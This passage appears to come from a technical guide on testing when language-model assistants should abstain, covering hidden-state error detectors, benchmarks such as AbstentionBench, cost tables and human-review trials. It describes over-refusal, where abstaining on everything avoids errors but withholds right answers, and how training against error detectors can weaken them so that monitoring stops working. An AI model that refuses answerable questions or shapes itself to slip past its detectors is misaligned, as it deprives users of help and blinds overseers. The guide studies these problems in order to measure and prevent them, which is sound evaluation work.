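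**Training should stop if the detectors degrade.** Fewer alarms can mean fewer errors or a weaker detector, so the developer has to measure the share of errors that raise an alarm. Suppose a detector flags 59 of 100 errors before training. If the model later makes 80 errors on the same questions and the detector flags 47, it still catches about 59% of them. If it flags only 20, it catches 25%, and training should stop even if accuracy is rising. The reserved detectors need the same check, but only at a few points fixed in advance, since frequent checks would tempt the developer to adjust the training to suit those detectors.

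The developer should also save a version of the model from before the training. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* proposes running safety evaluations on that version and trusting the new one no more than the old. Tests of the old version can't reveal faults that the training introduced, but the developer can return to that version if a reserved detector has degraded, then change the questions or the reward. Adjusting the new version until the detector appears to work again would turn the last independent check into another training target.

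## How to test an abstention policy

After setting a cut-off or retraining a model, a developer must test whether the assistant abstains on the right questions. Counting refusals cannot show this, because an assistant that refuses everything also avoids every error. The developer needs enough questions with known answers to cover all four combinations of step found or missing and answer right or wrong.

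### Filling the four cases

Developers can't assign a question to a case in advance, because the case depends on the model. One model may reach Austin through a readable representation of Texas and another through a shortcut. Developers therefore have to run a large pool of questions, record each answer, its output probability and whether the search found the bridge, and then sort the questions into cases. A good pool mixes questions with strong associations, like those about the Eiffel Tower and the Sydney Opera House, with questions that lack them, such as the capital of the country that contains a little-known lighthouse.

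Since all of these ask for a capital, a difference between the groups is unlikely to come from the type of question.

Questions without a shortcut take the most care to select. For SOCRATES, Yang and colleagues searched documents for the subject and the answer together, and they also removed questions that a model could answer in other ways. For example, a model could guess the country from the name "University of Washington". A model could also correctly name the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born without using the year, because the answer, the United States, is also her country of birth.

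Most companies don't publish their training text, so these searches are usually approximate. OLMo 7B is an exception. Yang and colleagues found 110 shortcut-free questions for which OLMo knew both single facts at some point in its training. It answered 13 of them correctly at some point, and in 12 of those cases it had learned the single facts first.

The developer should ask the model for each single fact in a separate conversation and in several wordings, and count the fact as known only if the model is right every time. Questions where the model lacks a fact should be grouped separately. They are common in ordinary use and call for a lookup or abstention. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test for AI agents, applies a similar check. It pairs each task that an agent should carry out with a version that it should decline, and one of its scores counts only the pairs where the agent completed the task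 it should carry out.

Confident wrong answers are rare, so the developer may have to collect extra ones. The final figures must then weight each kind of case by how often it naturally occurs. For example, if 45% of a model's answers are right with the step found and 5% are wrong with the step found, the model is wrong 10% of the time when the step is found. A test containing 100 of each would, without weighting, put that figure at 50%.

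### Five policies on the same answers

This invented example shows 200 answers from one model, in their natural proportions:

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Step found | 90 | 10 |
| Step missing | 70 | 30 |

The next table compares five policies on these questions. A policy loses 1 point for each abstention and 1 + L points for each wrong answer, which gives the same ranking as the earlier scoring. The table assumes that an output-probability rule withholds 20 right and 20 wrong answers, and that writing out the missing steps corrects 20 of the 30 errors without making any right answer wrong. It leaves out the small penalty for the extra writing.

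| Policy | Coverage | Selective risk | Wrong answers avoided | Right answers withheld | Total cost, L = 2 | Total cost, L = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100% | 20% | 0 | 0 | 120 | 360 |
| Abstain if the step is missing | 50% | 10% | 30 | 70 | 130 | 190 |
| Abstain if the output probability is low | 80% | 12.5% | 20 | 20 | 100 | 220 |
| Write out missing steps, then answer | 100% | 10% | 20 | 0 | 60 | 180 |
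| Abstain on everything | 0% | – | 40 | 160 | 200 | 200 |

Abstaining when the step is missing halves the error rate among answered questions and avoids three quarters of the errors. But it also withholds 70 right answers, so at L = 2 its total loss is higher than that of answering everything. At L = 8 its total loss is lower than that of the output-probability rule, but only slightly lower than that of abstaining on everything.

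Public rankings can mislead in the same way. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* tests models on 6,000 factual questions. One of its scores, the hallucination rate, is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. A model can score this low by declining to answer almost every question it doesn't know the answer to, even if it knows very little.

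The main index rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and does not penalise refusals. When the test first appeared, the best score was 4.8 out of 100. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 43. Fable also had the highest accuracy, at 67%. If the index is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as its definition suggests, Fable got about 24% wrong. If L is above about 2.8, Fable's answers would be worse overall than no answers, so a hospital could not choose an assistant from this index alone.

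### What an internal signal has to beat

In the invented example, the missing-step rule has a lower error rate than the output-probability rule, but it also answers fewer questions. A fair comparison tightens the second rule until it too answers 100. If it then makes 8 errors instead of 10, the output probability is the better signal, and it needs no search of the hidden states. The developer should compare the internal signal with:

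- **Output probability**, which the model calculates anyway.
- **Agreement among repeated answers**, which needs much more computation.
- **A classifier that reads only the text.** It sees the question and the answer but no hidden states.
- **Written reasoning.** This can change the answers as well as help select among them, so total cost is a better comparison than error rate at equal coverage.

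A signal that performs worse than output probability on its own may still help when the two are combined. If abstaining based on output probability leaves 8 errors at 50% coverage and using both signals leaves 5, the search for the bridge is helping. But a weak baseline can exaggerate this gain. In their cybersecurity tests, Li and colleagues removed the output probabilities and repeated answers from the baseline. Hidden states then seemed to add more, even though the complete detector performed worse than before.

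Simple baselines can be hard to beat. In the study by Subhnil and colleagues, the rule based on solution length was better at finding the step that ruined a solution than even a probe trained on more than 500 of the test solutions.

A developer can make the comparison with text harder by writing misleadingly worded questions. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used 220 such requests to test whether a probe could identify the capabilities a request needed. The probe was right 79% of the time, and the text classifiers were right about 62% of the time. An equivalent test for missing steps could use questions that sound like simple recall but need two facts, and others that sound complicated but need only one. The study did not test whether answers were right, so it does not show that an error probe would have the same advantage.

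### What AbstentionBench measures

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, June 2025), the best-known public test of abstention, combined 20 datasets and tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones. The questions cover six reasons to abstain: unknown answers, false premises, outdated information, subjective matters, missing context and unclear intent. One question asks how much prednisone to give a dog and includes the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight.

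The main score is recall, the share of questions requiring abstention on which the model abstains. A language model judges each response, and its judgments were 88% accurate on a sample that people had checked. Partial answers can count as abstention, but a user might well act on them, so a test should record both abstentions and attempted answers. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) scored the two separately after steering models towards abstaining. Qwen 3.5 abstained in 88% of its responses, but in 60% it also attempted an answer.

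Two reasoning models in AbstentionBench abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. The benchmark covers 20 models, but this figure comes from only two pairs, DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. Letting s1.1 reason for longer made its answers more accurate, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, a later paper by Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), supports the finding. They tested open reasoning models from six families, including Qwen3. All the models abstained less reliably than people, and reasoning training again widened the gap between answering and abstaining. The models identified the missing information within about the first quarter of their reasoning, but often kept reasoning afterward.

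*DeclineCraft* (2026) compared one model with its reasoning on and off. Without access to documents, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly abstained on 45% of unanswerable questions with reasoning off and 7% with reasoning on. With reasoning on, it also attempted 96% of the answerable questions, up from 70%, which suggests that much of the change was a general increase in how often it answered.

Newer models still have clear gaps. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, tested three models from late 2025 on one AbstentionBench dataset for each reason to abstain. The table shows recall:

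| Reason to abstain | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown answer | 100% | 96% | 83% |
| Unclear intent | 100% | 84% | 96% |
| Subjective question | 86% | 93% | 100% |
| Outdated information | 73% | 36% | 20% |
| Missing context | 62% | 68% | 62% |
| False premise | 56% | 59% | 67% |

Some of these percentages appear to come from samples of only 14 or 23 questions, so small differences mean little. The low scores on outdated information may also be partly unfair, because the benchmark treats a question as unanswerable if its answer changed after the models' training ended, and a newer model may have learned the new answer. Developers can test current models with Inspect Evals' *AbstentionBench*, an open version of the benchmark.

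AbstentionBench scores what a model writes, not its hidden states. Most of its questions, like the payphone problem, also have a flaw that a careful reader could notice, so a model could get a perfect score and still confidently answer "Sydney".

### Removing the bridge

One way to test an abstention policy is to remove the intermediate step and see whether the assistant abstains more often. This is easiest with invented facts. The developer puts facts such as "The Harrow Bell is in Estovia" and "The capital of Estovia is Marn" in the prompt, then asks for the capital of the country that contains the bell. Next, the developer replaces the first sentence with an irrelevant one of similar length and asks again. The assistant should now abstain, because nothing in the prompt connects the bell to Marn.

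The developer can also suppress the bridge in the hidden states without changing the question, using a random change of the same size as a control. If the assistant then abstains or names another capital, it was probably using the bridge. If it still answers "Paris", it probably has a shortcut, and abstaining would have withheld a correct answer. The developer should therefore score the answers as well as the refusals. The method used to remove the bridge should also differ from the one the assistant uses to detect it. Otherwise, the test will delete exactly what the detector reads, which triggers abstention automatically and shows only that the detector is running.

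A related experiment shows why an abstention policy has to be tested on paired versions of the same questions. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, gave eight models 194 multiple-choice questions based on Arctic research, each with an option to abstain. They asked each question twice, once with the right answer among the options and once with a wrong answer in its place. ChatGPT Astra abstained on 74% of the questions when no option was right, but it also abstained on 63% of them when the right option was there, so the first figure alone would overstate how well it detects a missing answer. ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained when the right option was there.

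Removing the right answer raised abstention by an average of 5 percentage points. The increase was clearly more than chance in only two models, Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 (11 points each). The findings are obscure, so the models may often have been unable to tell whether the right answer was there. A developer running the bridge test should also expect a small effect if the model doesn't know the facts, which is another reason to check first that it knows them.

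### Changing the middle fact

A different test changes the bridge and checks whether the answer changes with it. Suppose a document says a statue has moved from Peru to Brazil, and the question asks for the main language of the country where it stands. The answer should change from Spanish to Portuguese. A control version moves the statue from Lima to Cusco, which are both in Peru, so the answer should stay Spanish.

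Jin, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, ran this kind of test on models that reason in their hidden states instead of in words. The task was a puzzle that describes links between items and asks which of two items can be reached from a starting point. The researchers changed a link so that the other item became the right answer, then calculated

share that follow the change = right both before and after / right before

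In one small model, accuracy on the original puzzles rose from 73% to 91% over ten rounds of training, while the share of its right answers that changed as they should when the puzzle was edited fell from 70% to 28%. You could not see this drop from accuracy alone. By the end of training, the model was right on 97% of puzzles after edits that should not affect the answer but on only 21% after edits that should, so the edits were not simply confusing it.

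A model trained to write out its steps followed 73% of the changes, compared with 17% for the best version of the hidden-reasoning model, even though the latter was more accurate on the original puzzles. These were very small models on an artificial task, so the gap may be a different size in assistants. The same test design still applies to assistants, and developers should repeat the test at several points during training, since testing only the final version won't show when the problem began.

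To test an abstention policy, the developer should count how often the assistant gives the new answer ("Portuguese"), gives the old answer ("Spanish") or abstains. An assistant that used to ignore the change but now abstains has improved, though answering "Portuguese" would be better. The policy is meant to catch the error of confidently answering "Spanish".

### Fitting fresh detectors after training

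A detector fitted before training can fail afterwards because the signal has disappeared or because the model now encodes it differently. To tell these apart, the developer should collect hidden states from the new model, label its answers, fit a new detector and test it on questions not used to fit it. Suppose the old detector had an AUROC of 0.80 before training and 0.62 afterwards. If the new one reaches 0.79, the signal is still there in a different form, and the developer can replace the old detector. If the new one also gets 0.62, this kind of detector can no longer detect much of the signal.

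The score can drop even if training hid nothing, because training may have fixed the errors that were easy to detect and left the ones that were always hard to detect. The developer can check this by comparing the old and new models only on questions that both get wrong or both get right. If the old model's errors on these questions are easy to detect and the new model's are not, training has probably made the signal harder to read.

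Fitting a new detector takes little labelled data. Yuan and colleagues needed only 20 labelled maths problems to train a probe that reached an AUROC of 0.96 on Qwen2.5-3B, though the doubts about their other high scores apply to this one too. The developer should also refit the text-only classifier. If the new probe no longer outperforms it, the probe may be detecting little more than the style of the new answers.

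### New topics

A policy that works on geography may fail on medicine, so the test should include whole subjects that the developer did not use to train the detector or choose the cut-off. The developer should keep the cut-off fixed and report coverage and selective risk for each subject separately.

*Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a detector failing on new material. The researchers computed a direction, the average difference between the hidden states for right and wrong answers to 50 questions, and used it to choose among possible answers. A direction learned from school science questions also worked on some related academic subjects, where it beat output probability by 6 to 20 percentage points, but it failed on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. Errors like "Sydney" resemble misconceptions, so a detector fitted to ordinary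 factual questions might miss them. A later version of the paper is titled *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, which suggests a more sceptical view of the signal.

The developer may not have examples of bad questions in a new subject. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, avoid needing them. Their method watches a model's written reasoning for phrases such as "impossible to determine" and interrupts it when they become too frequent. To set the cut-off, they take n solutions to well-posed problems, record the highest frequency reached in each, and sort these from lowest to highest. The cut-off is number k in the list:

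k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 99 solutions and α at 5%, k is 95. On problems similar to those 99, the method then interrupts at most 5% of the solutions to well-posed questions. The researchers tested it on different problems, where this guarantee no longer holds. They found that cut-offs based on the entropy of the output probabilities were unreliable when the problems changed. Their method is a good text-only baseline, although it cannot flag a confident error if the written reasoning contains no sign of doubt.

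### Testing the person and the machine together

If a person takes the cases that the assistant defers, the test has to count the errors that reach users from either of them. The reviewer's average accuracy is not enough, because the deferred questions may be hard for people too. Suppose that in the invented example the reviewer is wrong on 20% of the questions with a missing step and 4% of the others:

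| System | Questions reviewed | Errors in 200 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0 | 40 |
| Model writes out missing steps | 0 | 20 |
| Person takes 100 questions at random | 100 | 32 |
| Person takes the 100 with a missing step | 100 | 30 |
| Person answers everything | 200 | 24 |

The missing-step rule finds most of the model's errors, but sending the reviewer the questions it flags is barely better than sending random ones, because people find the flagged questions hard. Having the model write out the missing steps leaves fewer errors and takes none of the reviewer's time. Tests of the model and the reviewer on separate sets of questions could easily miss this.

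A realistic trial gives reviewers as many cases as they would face at work and runs long enough for them to get tired or start ignoring warnings. The developer can randomly vary whether reviewers see the model's tentative answer, then compare their error rates with and without it. It also helps to mix in some answers that the assistant would have given without review, because they show how many errors the policy lets through and keep reviewers from assuming that every case is doubtful.
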